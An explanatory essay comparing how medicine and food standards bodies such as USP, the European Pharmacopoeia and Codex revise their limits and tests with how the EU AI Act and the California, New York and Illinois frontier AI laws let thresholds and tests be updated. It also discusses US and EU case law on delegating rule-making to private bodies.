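# How pharmacopoeias and food standards are kept up to date, and what frontier AI safety rules can take from them

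## The standards bodies, and who can change frontier AI rules today

A pharmacopoeia is a published collection of quality standards for medicines. Each substance or product has its own entry, called a monograph, which gives its name, the limits it must meet and the laboratory tests for checking them. A food code defines products such as honey or infant formula, lists the additives manufacturers may use and sets limits on contaminants. Technical bodies revise both continually because chemists devise better tests, factories change their processes and unexpected hazards turn up. In many countries, the revised text binds companies without a new act of parliament.

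Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are much newer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed theirs between 2024 and 2026. Like a medicines standard, each law contains definitions and numbers that will go out of date, some of them quickly. The amount of computation that distinguishes a leading model one year may be ordinary a few years later. It therefore matters early on who may change the definitions, thresholds and tests, by what procedure, and how often.

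### A monograph and a food limit

The long-standing United States Pharmacopeia (USP) monograph on aspirin tablets, for example, requires a tablet to contain between 90 and 110 per cent of the aspirin stated on its label. Free salicylic acid, which forms as aspirin breaks down, may not exceed 0.3 per cent in a plain tablet. The tolerance for dissolution is 80 per cent of the labelled amount within 30 minutes in a stirred, mildly acidic solution. The instructions for building the stirring apparatus and the number of tablets to test are in a general chapter, which sets one method for many products. A change to the chapter on dissolution therefore alters the test for every tablet whose monograph cites it. The laboratory also needs a reference standard, a characterised physical sample of aspirin against which it compares the tablet.

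The Codex Alimentarius, the international collection of food standards, caps total aflatoxins at 15 micrograms per kilogram in peanuts that still await processing. Aflatoxins are poisons that certain moulds produce, and long exposure to them causes liver cancer. The limit comes with a sampling plan because mould may infest only a few kernels in a sack, so two handfuls from the same sack can give opposite results. The inspector draws a 20-kilogram sample, grinds it and tests the mixture.

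Both rules have a definition of what is regulated, a threshold, and a test. Looking for the same parts in the AI laws is useful because different people control each one.

### The bodies that write the standards

USP is an organisation as well as a book. Eleven physicians founded it in Washington in 1820, when apothecaries in different states made the same remedy to different recipes, and it remains a private non-profit body. Under USP's *Rules and Procedures of the 2025-2030 Council of Experts* (2026), a Council of Experts and its expert committees decide the content of the pharmacopoeia and its companion volume, the National Formulary. The committees are groups of appointed specialists who draft and vote on standards. The Council works in five-year cycles, and each of its members chairs one committee. It can amend its procedures mid-cycle if USP's Board of Trustees and the Council of the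 Convention, which represents USP's member organisations, approve.

USP also publishes the Food Chemicals Codex, a set of identity and purity specifications for food ingredients such as citric acid, sweeteners and preservatives. The US National Academy of Sciences published the first edition in 1966, and USP took it over in 2006. It has no connection with the Codex Alimentarius, despite the similar name. USP's procedures use "effective" for standards in this book that have come into force and "official" for those for medicines. The official date is the day a published revision of a medicines standard becomes binding.

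The European Pharmacopoeia is based on a convention that eight countries signed under the Council of Europe in 1964, agreeing to write common medicines standards and apply them at home. The convention now has about forty parties, including the European Union and several countries outside it, such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A commission of national delegations adopts the texts, supported by a secretariat in Strasbourg. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Revision Process for Global/National Pharmacopoeias*, a guide for manufacturers, the European commission adopts a text only by unanimous agreement, whereas a USP expert committee needs a majority. In both systems, anyone with a stake, including a manufacturer, may ask for a revision and comment on the published draft.

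Governments run the Codex Alimentarius. Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up its commission in 1961 and 1962. Under the Commission's statutes and rules, any member nation of either agency may join, each member has one vote, and observers may speak but not vote. The statutes give the Commission two aims, consumer health and fair practices in the food trade, and these can conflict when a strict limit shuts out some countries' exports. The statutes also list amending published standards among its purposes. Codex texts are voluntary until a country writes them into national law, and a new one can take several years to develop, according to the Commission's *About Codex texts*.

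The Commission relies on separate panels of scientists, convened by FAO and WHO, for its toxicology. One panel, which dates from 1956, covers additives, contaminants and veterinary drug residues. A second covers pesticide residues, and a third covers microbes. These experts serve as individuals and estimate how dangerous a substance is at a given intake. Government delegates then decide what limit to set.

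USP leaves the decision to specialists, the European Pharmacopoeia to national delegations that must all agree, and Codex to governments with one vote each. In all three, a standing body can rewrite the technical text through a known procedure. The four AI laws differ considerably on this.

### The EU AI Act, its code and its standards

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to European Commission guidance, the rules for general-purpose AI models already apply. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use in hiring, and changed some of the Act's update clauses.

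The central provision for frontier models is Article 51, on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as more efficient algorithms or better hardware. A delegated act is a legal measure that the Commission adopts by itself, within limits that the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) have set in the parent law.

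Article 51 says the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary", but it leaves the Commission to judge when that is and sets no date for a review. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, still has the original threshold of 10^25. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria for doing so are in an annex that the Commission can also amend by delegated act. A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm in the EU than it would under a law that relied on the number alone.

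Parliament and Council keep control over the power they have delegated to the Commission. The 2024 version of *Article 97* delegates it for five years from 1 August 2024 and requires the Commission to report on it at least nine months before the period ends. The delegation then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or Council objects. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, a reproduction of the same chapter, shows that either institution can also revoke the power at any time, although acts already in force survive, and that the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts an act. Either institution can block a new act during a waiting period of three months, which can be extended to six.

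Most of the Act lies outside this delegation. According to the European Commission's (2025) published answers on the Act, amendments go through the legislative procedure, and the Commission may adapt only certain parts, such as the frontier threshold and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission must review the high-risk list every year and may add uses under existing headings, but a new heading needs legislation. The European Commission's *Article 112* requires a wider evaluation, which covers the need for new headings, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

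The list of prohibited practices can change only by the slower route. The Commission must assess each year whether the list needs amending but cannot amend it. When applications that generate fake nude images of real people spread, a ban on them had to come through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 for other reasons. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. Eight months is quick for EU legislation, and it helped that a bill was already under way.

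Article 51 determines which models the law covers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers how providers should test them. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they meet the Act's duties. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, appointed chairs wrote the text, and hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society contributed over three rounds of feedback. The Act requires the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate the "review and adaptation" of codes as appropriate, in particular in light of emerging standards. It does not specify who votes on a revised code, what majority it needs or how often a review must take place. USP's written procedures are far more definite on each of these points.

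The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity by approving it through an implementing act, a measure for carrying out a law uniformly across the Union. Under the new Article 56(6), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission monitors the codes, assesses whether they cover the Act's obligations and publishes the result. It can still write common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. A revised code now affects non-signatories only indirectly, as evidence of what good practice looks like.

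Harmonised standards are eventually meant to supply the detail. The Commission requests them, and European standardisation organisations, which are separate from the EU institutions, write and revise them. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the standards' delayed preparation as one reason why compliance for high-risk systems had proved more burdensome than expected. Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the code until a harmonised standard for them exists, so for now the code supplies the detail for frontier AI.

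### California's SB 53

The governor of California signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

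By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that any update takes effect only if the Legislature adopts it. The summary from the Governor of California (2025) describes yearly recommendations for updates "to the law", but the statute requires them only for the three definitions. No agency has a standing task to review the statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident) or its list of critical safety incidents.

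The Department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and should align with a federal definition where that suits the purposes of the act. It must take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It must also weigh whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple it is to determine this, and whether an outsider can verify it. These last three criteria favour measures a company can forecast, such as computation and revenue. A threshold based on dangerous abilities might track risk better, but nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists.

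An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Amendments replaced that power with the Department's annual report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A regulator could have changed the definition within months, without waiting for a legislative session. But the definition decides which companies the law applies to in full, and a legislature may reasonably want that choice to stay with people whom voters can remove. Only a small power to make regulations remains. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least equivalent to California's, so that a company can satisfy both at once, and it must revoke the designation when the equivalence ends.

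### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm commentary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act close to California's SB 53. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the definition of catastrophic risk match SB 53 almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

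Enforcement differs in that a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. Under section 1429, the office can make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as requiring information after an incident or the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the authority broad, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another legal commentary, also points to the office's rule-making role.

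The office has real room to change reporting requirements, although a company might argue that a power to "consider" requirements does not include a power to impose them. It has very little room to change the thresholds, because the figures are in the statute and section 1429 contains no power to amend a definition. A rule that replaced 10^26 with another number would contradict the act it was meant to implement. The office could probably still write rules on how to count operations, or on when a modified model needs a new report, and such rules would move the boundary a little without changing the number.

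From 1 January 2028 the office must also send the governor and the leaders of both chambers a yearly report with "recommended updates to this article, if any". These recommendations can cover the whole act, not just three definitions as in California. Large developers pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares, so this work does not depend entirely on the state budget.

### Illinois's SB 315

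Illinois followed with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it is the first state law to require independent third-party audits of frontier AI. Under the Act, large developers must file disclosure statements from 2027, and must publish a safety framework and commission a yearly audit from 2028.

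The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million, and the act's own sections contain no general power to make rules. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act, can set the form and contents of the disclosure statement and designate equivalent federal laws on its website, but any other change is up to the General Assembly. From 1 January 2029, the agency must report every year on incidents and recommend updates to the act, "if any".

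One requirement in the act can change without action by the General Assembly. Auditors must work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so their duty changes when the profession changes its standards. The profession may not yet have agreed, though, on what a good audit of a frontier model looks like.

The bill sat in committee for about a year, then passed both houses within eighteen days of its first floor amendment, a pace that few standards committees could match. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a legislative tracking record, shows that the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee in April 2025 and stayed there until May 2026. A senator filed the first floor amendment on 11 May, the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, and the record marks it as through both houses on 29 May. A legislature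 can move fast when its calendar and a broad majority line up, but it may do nothing for a year when they do not, and a company or regulator waiting for an overdue correction cannot know in advance which will happen.

### Who may change what

The state laws contain thresholds for deciding whom they cover and duties to assess, publish and report, but almost no tests. Each large developer writes its own framework, defining the capability levels that would count as dangerous, the assessments that would detect them and the safeguards that would follow. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. No state body approves the change. In pharmaceutical terms, each manufacturer writes its own monograph and is legally required to publish it, keep to it and explain its revisions. This lets a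 company revise a test as soon as it learns that the test no longer works, but it also means that the party with the most to gain from an easier test decides what the test is. The Illinois audit checks whether the company has done what the act and its framework require, not whether the framework is good enough.

The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Law | Part of the rule | Who may change it | Procedure | How often |
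|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 threshold; benchmarks and indicators for systemic risk (Art. 51) | European Commission | Delegated act, after consulting national experts; Parliament or Council may block it | "When necessary"; no fixed interval |
| EU AI Act | List of high-risk uses (Annex III) | Commission within existing headings; Parliament and Council for new headings | Delegated act, or legislation | Review every year |
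| EU AI Act | Prohibited practices | Parliament and Council | Legislation on a Commission proposal | Commission assesses the need every year |
| EU AI Act | Duties on providers of frontier models | Parliament and Council | Legislation on a Commission proposal | Wider evaluation of the Act by 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| EU code of practice | Detailed commitments, including model evaluation | Drafters and participants whom the AI Office brings together | Review and adaptation; Commission publishes an assessment of adequacy | "As appropriate"; no fixed interval |
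| EU harmonised standards | Technical methods | European standardisation organisations | Their own procedures, on a request from the Commission | No interval in the Act |
| California SB 53 | "Frontier model", "frontier developer", "large frontier developer" | Legislature | New statute, after a Department of Technology report | Recommendations every year, the first by 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Other definitions and all duties | Legislature | New statute | No scheduled review |
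| California SB 53 | Federal reporting rules that count as equivalent | Office of Emergency Services | Regulation | At any time; must revoke when equivalence ends |
| New York RAISE Act | Definitions and thresholds | Legislature | New statute, after a report from the Financial Services office | Recommendations every year from 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Implementing detail; possibly extra reporting and publication duties (§ 1429) | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Regulation | At any time |
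| Illinois SB 315 | Definitions, thresholds and duties | General Assembly | New statute, after an agency report | Recommendations every year from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure form; equivalent federal laws | Emergency management agency | Notice on its website | At any time |
| All three state laws | Capability thresholds and tests in a company's framework | The developer | Own decision; publishes material changes with reasons within 30 days | Review at least once a year |

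The three state laws also have no mechanism for staying consistent with one another. They share a threshold today because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text. If California's Legislature changes its threshold in response to the recommendations due by January 2027, the other two will stay the same until their own legislatures change them. Pharmacopoeias have the same difficulty across borders, and the European, Japanese and US bodies set up a joint discussion group to harmonise their texts. The closest the three state acts come to this is their provisions for designating equivalent federal rules, which deal mainly with incident reporting.

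The state laws do provide for advice at regular intervals. A yearly public report costs little and puts a dated recommendation on record, so anyone can see whether the legislature adopts it, but the report changes nothing by itself. A USP expert committee that finds an impurity limit too loose can publish a draft, take comments and vote in a new limit. If California's Department of Technology finds that 10^26 operations no longer describes the frontier, it can only write to the Legislature. The New York office and the Illinois agency will be in the same position once their reports begin. In the EU, the Commission may change the threshold but not the duties that follow from crossing it. Only the legislature that passed the law can update those parts of the rules.

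## Giving an expert body's text the force of law

If only a legislature can correct an out-of-date number in a statute, one remedy is to put the number in a separate document that a body of specialists can revise, and have the statute refer to that document. The drafter must first choose which parts stay in the statute and which parts the specialists may change.

US drug law has the longest record of dividing the work this way. Since 1906, Congress has set the ban on adulterated drugs, the penalties and the exceptions by statute, and has let the United States Pharmacopeia (USP) set the limits and tests. Congress also let USP help define what counts as a drug, but the courts have been far less willing to accept that.

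### The adulteration rule in US drug law

Section 351(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* applies to any drug that a seller presents under a name listed in an "official compendium", which usually means USP or its companion, the National Formulary. The rule covers aspirin tablets whether or not the packet mentions USP. The tablets count as adulterated if their strength differs from the compendium's standard or their quality or purity falls below it. Shipping adulterated tablets across state lines is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

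The government must judge strength, quality and purity by the compendium's own tests. This protects a company from a regulator who finds fault by some unfamiliar method, but a poor official test would leave the regulator stuck. The statute therefore has a fallback, which dates from 1938:

1. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), concludes that the compendium has no test for some property or that its test is insufficient.
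2. The Secretary must bring this to the attention of the body that revises the compendium.
3. If that body does not prescribe a sufficient test "within a reasonable time", the Secretary must issue regulations that prescribe one.

If a cheap substitute gives the same laboratory reading as the genuine ingredient, a fake batch passes the test. Under section 351(b), the FDA can tell USP and, if USP does nothing, write a test that distinguishes the two. The section does not let the FDA tighten a purity limit it thinks is too loose. Anne Stark (2018), in the *Food and Drug Law Journal*, points out that this fallback gives the government something like an informal veto over test methods but no authority to reject the standards themselves. To address a loose limit, the FDA has to use other powers, such as the conditions it sets when it approves a particular product.

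The fallback has two weaknesses. The statute does not define a reasonable time, and nothing happens until the Secretary decides that a test is inadequate. The EU AI Act's clause on updating its computation threshold has the second weakness too. The drug law at least names someone else to do the work if USP does not, which gives USP a reason to respond promptly if it wants to keep writing the tests.

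Under the statute, a drug that departs from the compendium is not adulterated if its label plainly states the difference in strength, quality or purity. In 1934 a federal court in New York ruled that the word "special" was not specific enough on the label of a codeine cough medicine that fell short of the National Formulary's standard.

Outside these provisions, the government has little formal control over the text. A separate section of the U.S. Code, in force since 1943, authorises the Secretary to cooperate with scientific societies in revising USP, but it neither requires the Secretary to take part nor grants a veto.

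### Which edition binds

A law that incorporates an outside text has to specify which version applies. A static reference adopts one dated edition, and later changes have no legal effect until a legislature or agency adopts them. A dynamic reference adopts whatever edition is current.

In 1896 the Ohio Supreme Court held in *State v. Emery* that the state's adulteration law could only mean the 1880 edition of USP, which was current when the law was passed. Prosecutors had charged Emery with selling substandard cochineal, a red colouring for medicines. His cochineal met the standard in the 1880 edition but fell below the one in the 1893 edition, which was in use when he made the sale. The judges reasoned that the legislature could not have known the contents of a book that did not yet exist. They also said that applying the later edition would have let the book's revisers "create and define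 the offense", a power that the legislature could not give away.

The same reasoning could also save a prosecution. A Pennsylvania trial court threw out a charge over weak essence of ginger because it found that the state's 1909 drug law gave legislative power to the editors of USP. On appeal, Judge Head (1915), in *Commonwealth v. Sweeney*, reinstated the charge. He read the law as referring only to the editions that existed when the legislature passed it, so it gave the editors no legislative power. In Maine, three years later, a pharmacist accused of illegally keeping whisky argued that it was a medicine because the 1905 edition listed it. A later revision had dropped it, but Maine's highest court applied the 1905 edition, so whisky was still a drug under state law.

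Federal drug law does not allow this solution. Stark observes that the statute defines a compendium to include "any supplement" to the named books, so Congress plainly meant to adopt future revisions. Because the reference is dynamic, a new purity limit binds manufacturers nationwide without a vote in Congress or a decision by the FDA.

States still differ. Minnesota adopts the most recent edition by rule, whereas Wyoming's rules exclude later ones.

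Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress. When an agency writes an outside publication into its regulations, the general rules on "incorporation by reference" limit it to the edition approved at the time. The FDA's food additive rules show how outdated such a reference can become. Many of them require an additive to meet the specifications in the Food Chemicals Codex, now a USP publication. In 1999 the FDA updated these rules from the 1981 third edition to the 1996 fourth edition. It did not update them again until 2013, when it adopted the seventh edition after a petition from USP, which had already published the eighth.

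The publisher had to ask the government to stop citing an old edition, and for about ten years the rules pointed to specifications that newer editions had replaced. Companies had to keep the old text because it was the one with legal force. But a static reference also means that public officials review each new edition before it binds anyone, a check that is missing under the dynamic reference in section 351(b). Tests of AI models can lose their value within months as models improve or train on the questions, so the delay in the additive rules would be too long for them.

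### The objection that Congress gave its power away

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not transfer it. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to leave choices to others if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test is lenient. The Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment on the Court's latest ruling on the doctrine.

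Stark argues that the drug law fails even this test. Congress gave USP no criteria for writing or revising standards and gave no agency the power to reject them. In her view, the problem is worse because USP is a private organisation, so voters cannot remove its experts and federal rules on public consultation do not apply to it.

Walton Wheeler, general counsel of the drug company Eli Lilly, defended the law in 1946 by arguing that Congress had only required honest labels, because a seller who uses a USP name claims to meet the USP standard. Stark replies with an example from the legal scholar Thomas Christopher. Before any law exists, a merchant who sells impure sulphur as "sulphur" deceives nobody. The label becomes false only once a statute makes USP's specification the legal meaning of the word, so USP still controls what the merchant may print.

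James Beal, who chaired USP's trustees and suggested the label exception, relied instead on that exception, which he traced to the *Emery* decision. He reasoned that because a manufacturer may always follow another standard and say so on the label, a change in USP does not alter anyone's legal duties. This overstates the point, since a manufacturer whose product falls short after a change must alter the product or the label, or face prosecution. Still, the exception greatly reduces USP's power over companies, and it answers the worry about private power better than Stark allows.

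Other defences compare USP's role with delegations that the Supreme Court has upheld. In 1911 a federal judge rejected a challenge to that role in a case about jalap, a plant used as a laxative, relying on an earlier ruling that let the Secretary of War decide whether particular bridges obstructed shipping. But the Secretary applied a criterion written by Congress, while USP writes hundreds of criteria of its own. A closer precedent dates from 1908, when the Supreme Court accepted a law under which a private railway association fixed the standard height of freight-car couplings, though the association set only one number, once. Appeals courts have also let safety regulators adopt industry codes on cranes and chemicals, but in those cases a government official chose an existing text and could have refused it.

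Stark concludes that none of these arguments works and that the arrangement is almost certainly unconstitutional, but no court has struck it down. One reason she considers is that USP publishes drafts, takes comments and restricts conflicts of interest, so few companies have had cause to sue. This helps to explain the law's survival, but it is a weak legal defence, because in 2001 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can make an unlimited grant of power constitutional by declining to use some of it.

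### Deciding what counts as a drug

Courts have been much more resistant to the part of the law that lets USP affect who is regulated. The statutory definition of "drug" includes any article recognised in USP. Read literally, this would let USP's experts extend the FDA's jurisdiction by adding an entry. In the 1970s the FDA used this clause to regulate high-dose vitamins as drugs. A federal appeals court in New York twice rejected this, partly because the agency did not treat lower doses of the same listed vitamins as drugs.

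A district court in New Jersey went further in 1975, in a case about a home pregnancy test. It held that the clause "cannot be taken literally" and treated a listing in USP only as initial evidence that something is a drug, which the manufacturer could rebut. Stark finds this incompatible with the statute's wording. As a result of the ruling, the FDA now relies mainly on the other parts of the definition, which depend on a product's intended use.

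The line the courts have drawn is useful for AI law. A state AI act that let private experts change its computation or revenue threshold for coverage would resemble the drug definition that judges would not enforce. Letting experts revise how a developer tests a model the law already covers would be closer to adopting a USP method for measuring dissolution.

### A contaminated steroid and the limits of a USP chapter

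The most direct modern challenge came from a criminal case. In 2012, contaminated steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy company, caused a fungal meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. Prosecutors charged the company's president, Barry Cadden, and others with racketeering and related crimes. The indictment described at length how the company had broken Chapter 797, USP's general chapter on preparing sterile medicines. The defendants asked the court to dismiss most of the charges, arguing that Congress had let a private association write criminal law.

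Judge Richard Stearns (2016), in *United States of America v. Barry J. Cadden, et al*, accepted much of their account. He agreed that Congress had given USP's committees no guidance and that the FDA could not accept or reject their revisions. He also agreed that prosecutors could not tell the jury that USP had the force of law or that breaking one of its standards was in itself a crime. But he refused to dismiss the charges, because the government was accusing the defendants of fraud for telling customers that their drugs complied with USP when they did not, and that is a crime whoever wrote the standard. He found no constitutional bar to Congress looking to USP's best practices for help with technical matters.

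Stearns then kept the indictment from the jurors, because a lay reader might have thought every breach of Chapter 797 was a crime. He planned to instruct them that USP did not define crimes, and that they could consider breaches only as evidence of misrepresentation, causation or recklessness.

The ruling has limited reach. The government had already said it would not argue that USP had the force of law, so nobody defended the position that Stearns rejected. Chapter 797 also concerns how pharmacists work, whereas section 351(b) deals with a finished drug's strength, quality and purity. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and another court may rule differently in a case about a substandard tablet.

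### Private bodies after *Consumers' Research*

In 2025 the justices stated more clearly what a private body may do, in a case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas and people on low incomes. Telecoms companies must pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets each quarter. For each rate, a private non-profit company adds up the telecoms companies' expected revenues and estimates the programmes' costs. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the FCC had in effect let this non-profit set the rate.

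The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* rejected the argument by comparing the FCC's arrangement with two earlier coal laws. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let large coal producers fix hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a replacement under which coal companies proposed minimum prices and a public agency could approve, reject or modify them. The FCC's arrangement resembled the replacement. The FCC appoints the private company's directors and approves its budget, the company may not make policy, and anyone who disagrees with it can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. The FCC also reviews the company's estimates before setting the rate.

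Consumers' Research replied that the FCC approved the estimates almost automatically. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, held that this did not matter as long as a private body's recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so". Three justices dissented, mainly because they regarded the charge as a tax that Congress should have set. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted whether a separate doctrine against private delegation has any sound basis.

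Litigation over horse racing in the United States shows a limit on how much power a private body can have over rules. In 2020 Congress authorised the private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority to draft national rules on doping and track safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could check that a proposed rule was consistent with the statute and suggest changes, but it had no say over the policy. A federal appeals court held the law unconstitutional because it gave a private body "the last word" on the rules (*The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black Keeps HISA from Crossing the Wire*, 2025).

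Congress responded by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, & modify" the rules, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). After that change, three appeals courts, including the one that had struck down the original law, accepted the authority's role in making rules, according to a Sixth Circuit opinion in the *HISA Petition Appendix* (2026).

Federal appeals courts still disagree about enforcement. The authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue in federal court. The Fifth Circuit considers this unlawful because the FTC can review a penalty only after the authority has imposed it. The Sixth Circuit considers that review sufficient, at least when the whole law is challenged, and notes that the FTC could write rules to give itself more control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) reports that petitions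 asking the Supreme Court to resolve the split were pending in early September 2026.

Judged by these cases, USP's position looks open to legal challenge. The FDA does not appoint USP's experts and cannot amend the limits they adopt, which do not need its approval. In USP's favour, it has no power to investigate or punish anyone, the FDA can replace an inadequate test, and a manufacturer can depart from the standard if it says so on the label. Courts may also hesitate to upset a system on which the whole medicines supply has relied for 120 years, but a new body would have no such history.

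### What this means for a private AI standards body

A federal law could safely let a private organisation draft tests for frontier AI if a public agency had the power to adopt, reject and rewrite them. The arrangement would be safe even if the agency accepted nearly every draft. Congress would also have to state the tests' purpose and the limits of the agency's authority, because the agency's own power must rest on an intelligible principle. Until the Supreme Court settles the dispute over private enforcement in horse racing, the agency would be the safer choice to handle investigations and penalties.

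*Consumers' Research* offers little support for letting a revision take effect automatically if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, though this would save time. Under the FCC's rules, the quarterly rate is "deemed approved" after fourteen days, but by then the FCC has already reviewed the estimates, set the rate and published it, so the clause only ends its chance to reconsider. If an agency had never examined an AI test, a court could well conclude that the private body had made the rule alone.

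Congress could avoid the private-delegation problem by creating the body itself and keeping the power to appoint most of its board. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railway company, as part of the government for similar reasons. The new body's directors would be more exposed to political pressure than USP's experts are, and the constitutional rules on appointing federal officers might apply to them.

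A standard can also have legal consequences without being binding. Under the reasoning in *Cadden*, a developer that falsely told customers it had followed a private testing standard could face fraud charges even if no law required it to follow the standard. Similarly, California's SB 53 already forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Neither approach does much to constrain a developer that makes few commitments.

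The federal doctrine binds Congress, but state legislatures answer to their own constitutions and courts. State courts heard more than 85 per cent of the 2,506 nondelegation cases that came before federal courts and state supreme courts between 1789 and 1940, according to figures that Stark cites. A law that refers to the current edition of an AI standard could therefore be upheld in one state and struck down in another. Illinois may supply an early example, because it requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards without naming a particular document, let alone an edition.

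The fallback in section 351(b) would carry over to AI better than the section's other provisions. An agency could notify the standards body that a test no longer detects a dangerous ability, and write a substitute if the body did not respond. A fixed deadline for the response would suit AI better than the statute's "a reasonable time". The agency would need staff who could design such a test, and it would have to recruit them in advance.

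The label exception would work badly for frontier AI. A buyer can read on the label that a tablet is weaker and choose another brand, and the risk falls mainly on the person who takes it. If a developer announced that its model departed from a safety standard on biological weapons, the people at risk would include many who never used the model and could not refuse the risk.

### The European Pharmacopoeia and Codex

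The European Pharmacopoeia avoids the American dispute because governments write it. Its convention obliges each party to make the monographs official standards in its territory. Adoption must be unanimous, so no country has to apply a revision that its delegation opposed. The convention still binds the United Kingdom even after it left the EU.

Directive 2001/83/EC, on medicines for human use, gives the monographs a second legal basis in EU law by making them applicable to the substances and preparations they cover. If a monograph is not strict enough to ensure a substance's quality, a national regulator may ask the company for better specifications and must inform the pharmacopoeia authorities. This power is broader than the American fallback because it covers limits as well as tests, and the regulator can deal with the product at once instead of waiting for the standards body to act.

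On private standards, EU law is closer to the American position after *Consumers' Research*. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, EU institutions have not been allowed to give private bodies wide discretion. Private standardisation organisations will write the harmonised standards for AI, but following a standard gives a company a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission therefore decides on each new version, and companies can still prove compliance in another way.

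The Codex Alimentarius is not binding in itself, but ignoring it can cost a country money. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, in force since 1995, names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. Member states must base their food safety measures on those standards where they exist, and measures that conform to them are presumed lawful. A country may set a stricter limit if it has a scientific justification, which usually means doing its own risk assessment. The agreement refers to the Codex Commission's standards without specifying a date, so in practice the benchmark changes when Codex revises a text.

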